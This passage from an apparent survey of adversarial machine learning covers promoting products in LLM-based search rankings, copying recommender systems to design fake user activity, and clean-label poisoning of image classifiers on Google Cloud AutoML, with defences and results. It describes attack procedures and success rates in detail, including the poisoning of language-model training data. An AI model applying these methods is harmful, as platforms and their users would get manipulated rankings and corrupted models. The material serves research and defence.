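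Some search products use a language model to order the final list. In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, to design phrases that promote cameras in such lists. Without an attack, a camera's average position would be about 5.5. The phrases improved it to 3.37 on Llama and to between 3.32 and 3.92 on three other small open models. On Vicuna-7B, one of those three, they worked better than phrases designed on Vicuna itself, which improved the average position only to 4.03.

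On GPT-5.1, a much larger commercial model, the average was 5.76, no better than without an attack. The researchers did not claim that their method works reliably on closed models. They also didn't test whether a surrogate trained on GPT-5.1's own rankings would have done better. That comparison would show whether extraction is worth the effort here.

An open model may still help an attacker choose a method. *GEO-Bench* (2026) compared 15 ways of promoting a text and found that their order of effectiveness was much the same across language models, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. The size of the gain varied far more, and one method improved a text's ranking 3.4 times as much on Mistral-7B as on GPT-4o-mini.

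The correlations fell to between 0.17 and 0.59 when the benchmark compared language models with a cross-encoder, a smaller ranker that reads the query and passage together. Liu and colleagues used surrogates of this type in 2022. Such surrogates may be a poor guide to search systems that now use a language model to decide the final order of results.

### Defences for search systems

A search engine can't withhold its rankings, so most defences rely on detecting manipulated text. One approach is to reject text to which a language model assigns a low probability. Liu and colleagues found that the scores of their disguised phrases overlapped too much with those of ordinary writing for this to work well, because a strict limit would also reject legitimate pages. Repetition is easier to detect. Xing and colleagues found that their method sometimes added nearly the same phrase, such as "stainless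 steel body", to different products, and a site could search its listings for such duplicates.

Attacks that hide documents are harder to defend against. Li and colleagues point out that existing defences mostly inspect the documents that a search returns, so they never examine one that an attacker has pushed out of the results.

*RobustMask* (2025) instead masks words at random to make the ranker itself more reliable, aiming to guarantee that a limited change to a text can't alter its rank. Such guarantees are still rare against model extraction. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) lists formal assurance that defences work among the field's open problems.

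## Recommender systems: designing fake activity on an extracted copy

A recommender system chooses which films, games or products to show each visitor, based on what that visitor and others have clicked or bought. An attacker can try to make it promote an item by feeding it fake activity, rather than by changing the text of a page as in the attacks on search rankers. Yue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, copied recommenders without using any real user data, then used the copies to decide which fake activity to add.

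They tested two attacks. In profile pollution, the attacker adds items to a real person's history, which immediately changes that person's recommendations. In data poisoning, the attacker registers fake users, whose activity has no effect until the owner retrains the recommender.

The targets were sequential recommenders, which read the items in a person's history in order and predict the next one. The researchers trained these targets themselves on public datasets of films from MovieLens, games from the online shop Steam, and beauty products from Amazon. They used the published designs NARM, which reads a history one item at a time, and SASRec and BERT4Rec, which are Transformers.

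### Histories built from the recommender's suggestions

Unlike the sentences used to copy a translator, histories from one shop are no use for querying another, because the two shops sell different items. Yue and colleagues got around this by using the target's own suggestions:

1. Pick an item at random and submit it as a history of one item.
2. Record the ranked list of 100 suggestions that comes back.
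3. Pick one of the suggestions at random and add it to the history.
4. Submit the longer history, and continue until it has 200 items for MovieLens or 50 for the other two.

A sequential recommender learns to predict what people choose next, so a chain of its suggestions resembles the histories it learned from. Queries that follow such a chain also look like somebody browsing, which makes them hard to detect.

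The lists contain no scores, so the copy learns from pairs of items, as the search-ranking surrogates did. Training teaches it to score each listed item clearly above the next one and clearly above random unlisted items.

The main experiments used 5,000 histories for each target. The paper counts each history as one unit of the query budget, but the attacker must request a new list after every item. Building 5,000 histories therefore takes about a million requests at 200 items each, or about 250,000 at 50 items each.

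### Recall and agreement

To measure recall, the researchers hid the last item each real user had chosen, mixed it with 100 random items, and checked whether the model ranked it in the top ten. On average, the copies kept 94.54% of the original's recall. By this measure, a copy would work nearly as well as the original for someone who wanted a free replacement.

Recall hardly depended on realistic histories, though. Copies trained on random sequences of items did about as well, probably because the target's answers still showed which items tend to follow the last click. The difference appeared in top-ten agreement, the share of the target's ten best suggestions that were also among the copy's. It averaged 0.574 with histories built from suggestions and 0.452 with random ones. The table gives the average for the three designs:

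| Dataset | Items in the catalogue | Average real history | Agreement, random histories | Agreement, histories from suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 3,416 | 166 items | 0.536 | 0.667 |
| Steam | 13,046 | 13 items | 0.563 | 0.697 |
| Beauty | 54,542 | 9 items | 0.256 | 0.358 |

The Beauty copies were much worse, apparently because the data is sparse. The researchers made denser versions of this dataset by removing products and users with little activity. The SASRec copy reached an agreement of 0.651 when every remaining product and user had at least five interactions, and 0.791 when they had at least eight.

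These figures assume that the attacker knows the target's design and uses the same one for the copy. When Yue and colleagues tried every pairing of target and copy designs, copies that used NARM agreed most with the targets, with an average agreement of 0.597, and copies that used BERT4Rec agreed least, with 0.471. An attacker who doesn't know the target's design could therefore start with NARM.

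### Adding items to one person's history

To pollute a profile, the attacker first adds the promoted item to the end of the person's history as a placeholder. The attacker then uses the copy's gradient to find the ten most promising replacements, much as the translation attacks did for words, tries them on the copy, and keeps the one that works best. The researchers added ten items to each MovieLens history this way, and two to each Steam and Beauty history. They did not allow the promoted item to appear twice in a row.

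They measured success with a ranking score (NDCG@10) that is 1 if the promoted item comes first, 0.63 if second, 0.5 if third, 0.29 if tenth and 0 if below tenth. On Steam, the average score rose from 0.070 to 0.381. The next table averages the three designs and includes the results for fake users. "Popular" means the most popular fifth of items and "unpopular" the least popular fifth.

| Promoted items | Before | After adding to each history | After adding fake users |
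|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, popular | 0.207 | 0.979 | 0.256 |
| MovieLens, middle | 0.036 | 0.893 | 0.056 |
| MovieLens, unpopular | 0.007 | 0.740 | 0.022 |
| Steam, popular | 0.317 | 0.770 | 0.341 |
| Steam, middle | 0.011 | 0.359 | 0.020 |
| Steam, unpopular | 0.000 | 0.059 | 0.004 |
| Beauty, popular | 0.256 | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Beauty, middle | 0.027 | 0.256 | 0.220 |
| Beauty, unpopular | 0.004 | 0.189 | 0.119 |

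Adding ten films was enough to bring almost any film near the top. With two added items, the attack worked well for popular games but rarely for obscure ones.

The researchers also designed the additions directly on the target, to measure how much the attacker lost by working on a copy. For NARM, additions designed on the copy achieved 94.8% of the direct attack's performance on MovieLens, 66.2% on Steam and 55.6% on Beauty. The NARM copies had nearly the same top-ten agreement with their targets on MovieLens (0.747) and Steam (0.722), so agreement was a poor guide to attack success, as it had been with antivirus products. The researchers added fewer items on Steam, which may explain some of the gap.

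The attacker needs access to a person's account to read their history and add to it, for example with malware that clicks on the person's behalf. Yue and colleagues assumed this access and did not study how to get it. An attacker with it can already do worse things than get a game recommended, and each compromised account changes only one person's recommendations.

### Fake users and the problem within a problem

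Fake users can influence everyone's recommendations, and registering them doesn't require breaking into any account. The early methods were simple rules, according to *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024). Fake users clicked on the promoted item together with random items, or together with very popular ones. Later methods treat the choice of fake profiles as an optimisation problem:

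choose Z to maximise Σ E(f_Z(x)), where f_Z is the model f that minimises L(f, X ∪ Z).

X is the set of real histories and Z the set of fake ones. L is the error that the owner reduces when training on both sets together, and f_Z is the resulting model. E measures how prominently f_Z recommends the promoted item to a user with history x, and the sum covers all real users. The attacker controls only Z, but the result depends on f_Z, so evaluating each possible set of fake profiles requires training a model on it together with X.

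A simple example shows why the inner problem matters. Suppose a shop looks at a customer's last purchase and recommends the item most often bought after it. After buying a kettle, 60 customers bought a mug and 40 bought tea. After buying a toaster, 10 bought a butter dish and 8 bought tea. If a tea seller had ten fake customers buy a kettle and then tea, mugs would still lead by 60 to 50. If they bought a toaster and then tea instead, tea would lead by 18 to 10, and the shop would recommend it to everyone who buys a toaster.

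In this shop, the seller can work out the new model by counting. With a neural network, the attacker has to retrain a surrogate to see the effect of each set of fake profiles, and there are far too many sets to try them all.

Yue and colleagues used a shortcut to design fake profiles without retraining a model along the way. Each fake user alternates between the promoted item and items that, according to the copy, are unlikely to lead to it. A model trained on such profiles should learn that the promoted item can follow almost anything. They added fake profiles equal to 1% of the number of real ones (60 for MovieLens, 402 for Beauty and 3,345 for Steam), promoted 25 items at once, retrained the target and measured the scores again.

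The results varied widely by target model and dataset. The score of popular MovieLens items rose from 0.217 to 0.351 on SASRec but only from 0.202 to 0.205 on NARM. On Steam, fake users did little to raise the scores of any group of items. The effect was strongest on Beauty, where the average score rose from 0.066 to 0.240, even though the Beauty copies were the least faithful. Beauty products average six or seven interactions each, compared with around 300 for the films and games in the other two datasets, so each fake interaction probably has more effect.

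The paper reports relative gains of over 1,000% for unpopular items, but those items started close to zero. One unpopular film went from 0.007 to 0.022, which would still leave it out of nearly everyone's top ten.

### Does poisoning need a faithful copy?

Fake profiles designed on the copy worked about as well as profiles designed on the target. Yue and colleagues concluded that their method of generating profiles, rather than the quality of the copy, might be limiting the attack. If so, an attacker would gain little from a better copy without a better method.

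In *Sim4Rec* (2025), Wang, Su and colleagues instead found that closer copies led to stronger attacks. They tested two poisoning attacks with surrogates from several extraction methods. For one of the attacks, their best extracted surrogate did about as well as a surrogate trained on the real data. Both results can be right because Yue and colleagues compared a fairly good copy with the original, while Wang and colleagues included some very poor copies. On MovieLens, agreement for the SASRec copies in Wang and colleagues' main tests ranged from 0.332 to 0.723. A better copy may help a lot at the lower end of that range and much less at the upper end.

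Fake profiles can also fit one surrogate too closely. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that do address the nested problem, by repeatedly retraining a surrogate and adjusting the fake data. The researchers trained the surrogate on real histories, without extracting anything from the target. With one such attack, the share of MovieLens users who saw a promoted film in their top ten rose by 32% when the target had the same design as the surrogate. When the target had one of three other designs, the share rose by only 16% to 22%.

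Their remedy adds a step between the two levels. After each retraining, the attacker shifts the surrogate's weights slightly in the direction that weakens the attack most, then designs the fake profiles against this less favourable model. This makes the profiles depend less on the surrogate's exact weights. When the target was LightGCN, 4.2% of users had at least one of five promoted films in their top 20 before the attack. With 1% fake users, the older attack raised this to 4.9%, and the added step raised it to 6.4%. Most people would never see the promoted films, but reaching an extra 2% of users could be valuable to a seller on a large platform.

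*AlignPoison* (2026) designs targeted poisoning for a newer kind of system, the generative recommender, which produces the next item's identifier piece by piece, much as a language model writes a word.

### Access to histories, and other assumptions

Attackers have less need for extraction if they can obtain real user histories. Xie and colleagues consider such access reasonable, because attackers can use open interfaces or collect public profiles. Zhang and Chen (2023) disagree in *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems*, pointing out that nobody can browse other people's viewing histories on YouTube or TikTok, and that a review on Amazon reveals one purchase but not what else the reviewer bought. *Spattack* (2025) also says that assuming complete data is often unrealistic.

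Zhang and Chen's argument is the better one for large video and shopping sites. It is also the best argument for extraction, which needs only the target's recommendation lists. But it applies equally to profile pollution, because Yue and colleagues assumed that the attacker could read the victim's history.

The ranking scores don't measure how likely a real customer would be to see an item, because Yue and colleagues ranked each item against only 100 random others to save time. A game that comes tenth among 101 might come 1,000th in a catalogue of 13,046. Zhang and Chen ranked the whole catalogue instead, because sampling can bias the results. The sampled scores are still useful for comparing attacks.

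None of these experiments copied or poisoned a commercial recommender. Such a service might show ten suggestions instead of 100, limit how quickly an account can click, or mix in advertisements and new products. An attacker might also need thousands of accounts to create 5,000 separate histories.

### Better histories with fewer queries

Wang and colleagues found that chains of suggestions contain too many popular items and often repeat items, so the copy learns little about the rest of the catalogue. *Sim4Rec* makes common and repeated items less likely, then trains a generator to produce histories on which the copy and the target disagree. With 1,000 histories from a SASRec target for MovieLens, this raised top-ten agreement from 0.502 to 0.723. When the copy was a NARM model instead, agreement rose from 0.354 to 0.644, so the attacker had less need to know the target's design.

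*LLM4MEA* (Zhao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to simulate a customer. GPT-4o-mini infers the customer's taste from the history so far and picks items that suit it. Top-ten agreement was 37.74% higher than with the method of Yue and colleagues, averaged over three datasets and three designs. Using the language model for one target cost $7.69 when it picked five items at a time and about $38 when it picked one at a time, excluding any fees for querying the target.

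Much of the gain on sparse data came from a simpler change. Zhao and colleagues also added random histories that covered about 90% of the catalogue. On Beauty, with a NARM target, top-ten agreement was:

| Source of the histories | Agreement |
|---|---|
| the target's suggestions, picked at random | 0.321 |
| the target's suggestions, picked by the language model | 0.400 |
| random items only | 0.626 |
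| the language model's picks plus random items | 0.639 |

Random items alone worked nearly as well as the full method, and they worked better against BERT4Rec on the same dataset. The language model helped more on the denser datasets. When the catalogue is large and histories are short, covering the catalogue seems more important than imitating a believable customer, although a provider would probably notice random histories more easily.

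In *Data-Free Model Extraction for Black-box Recommender Systems via Graph Convolutions*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) also copied non-sequential recommenders, using a surrogate that treats users and items as a network. On LightGCN, their method did 17.4% better than methods that required some real data.

In *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also try to make the injected items less conspicuous. They favor items that people actually view together with the promoted one. For one MovieLens user, the older attack added the film *Montana* three times, along with unrelated westerns and musicals. The new attack added it twice, among films closer to the user's taste.

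This is weak evidence of stealth because it covers only one user, and the new sequence also repeats two other films. The method also needs records of which items people view together, which is some of the data that extraction was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Protecting the lists and finding the fakes

Unusual queries are harder to recognise here than with images because, as Zhang and Chen note, real people browse so irregularly that a provider can't easily define an abnormal history. They therefore proposed changing the recommender itself. During training, a second model learns from the recommender's lists, as a thief's copy would. The method calculates which items, in which positions, would most increase this copy's error, and trains the recommender to move its lists towards that arrangement while still making good suggestions.

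Zhang and Chen tested the new defence against the attack of Yue and colleagues with 3,000 histories. On the two MovieLens datasets, the copies became much worse, and the recommender stayed more useful than under the simpler defences of shuffling or reversing each list. On Steam, the recommender lost some quality, but the copy lost far more. Shuffling and reversing failed completely on Steam, where the copy sometimes recommended better than the protected original. The new defence's strength had to be tuned separately for each dataset, and Zhang and Chen didn't test whether attacks designed on the weakened copies would still work on the original.

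An easier defence is to show customers shorter lists. Zhao and colleagues found that copies improved steadily as the list grew from ten to 200 items, and few customers read that far. They also tried replacing a random tenth of each list with other items. On the Beauty dataset, this cut their own method's agreement from 0.639 to 0.448 but made no difference to the method of Yue and colleagues, whose agreement was already low at 0.321. Zhao and colleagues describe the effect on customers as slight, though it means one irrelevant suggestion in every list of ten.

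Owners can also watermark their recommendation lists. *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a secret key to label part of the catalogue "green" and gives those items a small advantage when they already rank near the top. If half of the items are green, 10,000 suggestions from an unrelated model should include about 5,000 of them, give or take 50. A count of 5,200 would be very unlikely by chance. Like other watermarks, this would not expose someone who uses a copy privately to design fake profiles.

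Fake users have no effect until the model is trained on them, so the owner has time to remove them before retraining. *SemanticShield* (2025) says that older detectors flag real customers too often and look only at patterns of behaviour, not at what the items are. It uses a language model to check whether the items in a profile make sense together. A profile that alternates between one lipstick and a series of unrelated products should look suspicious.

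Attackers can respond by making the profiles look more natural. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) adds written reviews to the fake ratings, but warns that emphasizing stealth too much can make an attack transfer less well. Yue and colleagues suggested hiding their alternating pattern by adding ordinary-looking items, which would leave less room in each profile for the promoted item.

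## Google Cloud AutoML: poisoned training images designed on a surrogate

An attacker who poisons an image classifier's training data, like one who plants fake users in a recommender, has to predict what the system will learn from it. Two studies from 2020 tested ways to do this on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trained a classifier on a customer's labelled photographs without revealing the model's design or training settings. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, and Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, uploaded datasets in which they had slightly altered a small share of the pictures. Some of the resulting classifiers mislabelled one particular photograph that the researchers had not altered.

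Both groups designed the altered pictures on surrogates they had trained themselves or downloaded. They used none of the service's outputs to do this, so neither group stole a model.

### Correct labels, altered pictures

In clean-label poisoning, an attacker can make a classifier call a certain otter a Labrador by altering training pictures of real Labradors so slightly that people still label them correctly. A cruder method is to add the otter's photograph to the training data with the label "Labrador", but anyone checking the labels would notice. The poisoned classifier works normally except on the chosen otter, so the owner's accuracy tests don't reveal the attack.

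In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues needed only one altered training image to make a network misclassify a chosen photograph when the victim was adapting an already trained network to a new task. Their method makes the altered image resemble the chosen photograph in the network's internal representation. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) extended the approach to networks whose outputs and design the attacker can't see. But training from scratch builds a new representation, and in a benchmark of networks trained this way, neither method succeeded more than 3% of the time.

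### Looking two training steps ahead

*MetaPoison* trains a surrogate for only two steps on data that includes the altered pictures, instead of retraining a network after every small change to a picture. It then measures how close the surrogate has come to making the desired mistake and calculates which pixel changes would have brought it closer.

Poisoned images designed on a single surrogate did not affect networks that started from different random values. Huang and colleagues therefore used 24 surrogates at different stages of training, and restarted each one from new random values when it finished training. Designing 500 images took about six hours of GPU time.

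They tested the method on CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training photographs fall into ten categories, and tried to get particular birds labelled as dogs. They changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, plus a slight shift in colour. When they altered 500 dog photographs, or 1% of the training set, ResNet20 networks trained from scratch labelled the chosen bird "dog" 72% of the time. The success rate fell sharply as the altered share dropped from 1% to 0.1%, although even one altered dog occasionally worked. When the victim adapted an already trained network instead of training a new one, about 25 altered pictures worked every time.

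### Matching gradients

*MetaPoison* would need more than 500 days of processor time to poison ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The method in *Witches' Brew* needs less than four hours.

Each training step moves the model's weights against the gradient of the loss. If the attacker could add the mislabelled otter, its gradient would push the model towards the mistake. Geiping and colleagues instead alter the Labradors so that their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction. They maximise

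cos θ = (a · p) / (length of a × length of p),

where a is the gradient that the mislabelled otter would produce and p is the combined gradient of the altered Labradors.

Suppose that a model has two weights and that a is (3, 4). If the unaltered Labradors have the gradient (4, −3), it is at right angles to a, and training on them doesn't help the attacker. If the alterations change the gradient to (4, 2), its cosine with a rises from 0 to 0.89. A training step that subtracts 0.01 times this gradient from the weights then lowers the loss on the mislabelled otter by about 0.01 × (3 × 4 + 4 × 2) = 0.2.

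The attacker needs one trained network and the images they will alter, but not the rest of the training data. The weights keep changing during training, so an alignment calculated for one set of weights could disappear. In the network that Geiping and colleagues examined, the alignment stayed positive throughout training.

Victims usually crop and flip their training images at random, which can disrupt the attacker's alterations. On CIFAR-10, this cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. Simulating the cropping and flipping while designing the poisoned images raised it back to 91.25%.

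### Results on Google's service

| | *MetaPoison* | *Witches' Brew* |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, just under 950,000 pictures |
| Success on the researchers' own networks | 72%, with 1% of pictures altered | 80%, with 0.05% altered |
| Share altered in the Google test | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Largest change to a colour value in the Google test | 8 of 255, plus a colour shift | 32 of 255 |
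| Success on Google's service | over 15%, across 20 trained models | 1 of 5 trained models |

The researchers' own networks had the same design as the surrogate but started from new random values. Both attacks worked less often on Google's service than on those networks, though the settings differ too much to measure the drop exactly.

The ImageNet result is weak evidence, because all five models were trained on the same poisoned dataset and tested on the same otter. One success in five is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 70%. But all five models ranked "Labrador retriever" among their top five predictions for the otter, which suggests that the poison had some effect in each run. The changes to the training images were also four times as large as those that worked on the researchers' own networks.

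The altered pictures make up a much larger share of their own category than of the whole collection. ImageNet's categories are similar in size, so 0.1% of the collection is about as many pictures as one category contains, and an attacker would have had to alter nearly every picture of a Labrador. In the *MetaPoison* test, 0.5% of the collection was 250 dog pictures, or one in 20 of the dog pictures.

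Both groups also knew the victim's data. Huang and colleagues trained their surrogates on the collection they later uploaded, and Geiping and colleagues downloaded a public ResNet-18 network trained on ImageNet. These surrogates were independent of Google's models, but an outsider attacking a real customer would rarely have such a close match.

### Why poison carries over

Demontis and colleagues showed that their formula for the transfer of evasion attacks also applies to poisoning, if the gradients measure how changing a poisoned example affects the model's error after training. They tested this on handwritten eights and nines, with 500 ordinary training images and up to 125 poisoned ones. They tried to raise the classifier's error on all images instead of one.

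The best surrogates for poisoning were generally those with the same amount of regularisation as the target, whereas simple surrogates had worked best for evasion. Regularisation is a training penalty that stops a model from fitting its data too closely, so it affects how much one unusual example can change the model. In some cases, poison designed on a surrogate did more damage than poison designed on the target itself.

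Demontis and colleagues used neural networks only as targets, because nobody had an efficient way to design this kind of poison on them. The benchmark in *Witches' Brew* fills part of the gap. It measured how often the attack worked on three network designs, with 1% of CIFAR-10 altered:

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
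| two of each design | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Mixing surrogates of different designs raised the attack's success rate against VGG11 from 8% to 35%, while using more surrogates of the same design didn't help. An attacker who doesn't know the target's design can therefore prepare for several designs at once, without querying the target.

### What extraction could add

A customer who trains a classifier for the first time has no earlier model for an attacker to copy. Extraction becomes possible when the owner retrains an existing model on new data, as is common with spam filters and recommenders. Even then, the attacker copies the current model but has to influence the retrained one.

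A copy that gives the same answers as the target can have different weights. This matters more for poisoning than for evasion, because gradient matching depends on how the loss changes with the weights rather than the pixels. If the owner retrains from new random weights, the new model's weights will also differ from the current model's. Since *MetaPoison* worked better when its poisoned images did not depend on any one network, a more faithful copy might not help the attack much.

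A surrogate could be more useful to an attacker if the owner keeps most of the old network unchanged and retrains the rest. Shafahi and colleagues needed only one poisoned image in that situation, but they knew the network's internal representation. A surrogate trained only on the original model's outputs may not reproduce that representation.

An attacker can also use queries to learn how the owner trains the model. Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, recovered training settings from several types of model and tested their attack on Amazon Machine Learning. Demontis and colleagues suggest using such techniques to estimate the target's regularisation and build a matching surrogate. For poisoning, knowing the regularisation may help more than raising the surrogate's agreement with the target by a few points.

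Extraction has a clearer use when an existing classifier labels the new training data. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) models this case with malware that an attacker has altered to fool one classifier. If 30% of the altered files also fool the labelling classifier, they enter the training set as "harmless" and poison the next model. The other 70% are labelled correctly and help the next model recognise such files. An attacker with a good copy of the labelling classifier could use an ordinary evasion attack to get more files mislabelled, without predicting how the next model will learn.

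Neither *MetaPoison* nor *Witches' Brew* compared an extracted surrogate with an independent one. The recommender experiments tested poison designed on extracted copies, but the evidence on how much a closer copy helps was mixed.

### What the attacker has to know

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in the technical report *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, divided an attacker's position into four parts, whose initials spell the word in the title: the features the model uses, its training algorithm, the training examples (instances) and the features the attacker can change (leverage). They then poisoned an Android malware detector with harmless apps that shared some features with a malicious one, and took away one kind of knowledge at a time:

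| What the attacker lacked | Success on the surrogate | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 50% | 50% |
| 40% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| 80% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| the training algorithm | 42% | 33% |
| 90% of the training apps | 69% | 27% |
| all of the training apps, with 43,865 similar ones instead | 36% | 29% |

Hiding features protected the detector best and also misled the attacker, whose surrogate predicted success in more than three quarters of cases. Against an image classifier, attacks succeeded 65% to 67% of the time when the surrogate had a different design, compared with 70% when the attacker had full knowledge. In that test the victim continued training an existing network, which may explain why design mattered less than in *Witches' Brew*.

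Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, gave the attacker 10% of the victim's training files and full knowledge of the features. They built surrogates from those files, without extraction, and used them to design a pattern of file changes. For evasion, they added the pattern to malware. For poisoning, they first added it to harmless training files, so that the classifier would learn to treat it as a sign of harmless software. The table shows how much malware with the pattern passed as harmless, using an ordinary classifier as the surrogate:

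| Files and size of the pattern | Evasion only | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, smallest | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Windows, largest | 100% | 100% |
| Android, 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Android, 500 features | 98.9% | 99.98% |

Poisoning helped when the pattern was small but added little when it was large. An attacker who can change the input freely has little reason to poison the training data, which is harder.

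The results changed when the researchers added a drift detector, which picks out new files that look unlike the training data so that a person can inspect them. In most tests it picked 500 files. Larger patterns made some malware stand out more, and adding more poisoned files could also lower the attack's success. One type of detector compresses each file into a few numbers and must be able to reconstruct the file from them. When many poisoned files crowd the region for typical harmless software, this detector learns to put files with the pattern elsewhere, where they look unusual.

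This happened even though every file the victim added in retraining was poisoned, which favoured the attacker. The attacker would not have learned about the detector from a surrogate of the classifier alone.

### Getting the pictures into the training set

On Cloud AutoML, the customer supplied the training data, so an attacker would have had to get altered pictures into the customer's collection. The researchers skipped this step by uploading the poisoned datasets themselves, so they did not measure how often an outsider could deliver the poison. Their results do show that Google's training process did not reliably neutralise it.

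Huang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could leave altered pictures on websites for automated collectors to find, contribute them to a service that accepts users' photographs, or rely on an insider. The first route gives the attacker little control over which pictures the collector takes or how it resizes them. Attackers can more easily get files into the training data of malware detectors, because the makers of these detectors use files from shared platforms where anyone can upload.

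The altered examples must also receive the label the attacker wants. Suciu and colleagues submitted modified versions of harmless Android apps to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Of the 11,847 modified apps whose originals still counted as harmless, 89% also counted as harmless. But an attacker can often change only some of a model's inputs. When Suciu and colleagues tested the attack on a system that predicts data breaches at companies, it succeeded 63% of the time if the attacker could influence many of the inputs and 5% if the attacker could influence few.

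### Filtering, provenance and robust training

Filters look for training examples that stand out, but clean-label poison is designed to blend in. Geiping and colleagues found that their altered pictures were distributed like ordinary ones, so filtering was little better than guessing. Suciu and colleagues tried a filter that rejects any example that lowers the model's accuracy by itself. It caught none of the poisoned apps, because they did harm only in combination. Another version, which searched for the causes of a known mistake, undid 15% of the attacks on the malware detector. On CIFAR-10, such a filter would require training more than 50,000 networks.

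Checking where data comes from looks more promising, because the attack needs a sizeable share of one category. Huang and colleagues advise owners not to let any single source supply a large part of the training set or of a category. With a 1% limit per source, for example, one source could supply only 13 pictures in a category of 1,300, while the *Witches' Brew* test on Google altered roughly a whole category. An attacker could spread the pictures over many accounts, so the limit works only if the owner can tell that the sources are really separate. *SAGE* (2026) instead starts from examples the owner has verified and cleans the rest based on their similarity to those examples.

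Robust training is meant to limit the effect of any poison that gets into the training data. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, reduces the influence of any one example. Geiping and colleagues had to give up more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 to bring their attack's success rate below 15% with this method, a loss few owners would accept. Stronger regularisation is a less drastic measure. Demontis and colleagues found that it made the simple models they poisoned less vulnerable, though too much regularisation also reduces accuracy.

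Defences that inspect only the data can fail for language models too. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned data that survived 11 such defences, including one that had another model paraphrase every training example, and recommends auditing the trained model as well. Auditing a poisoned image classifier is difficult because the owner doesn't know which photograph the attacker chose.
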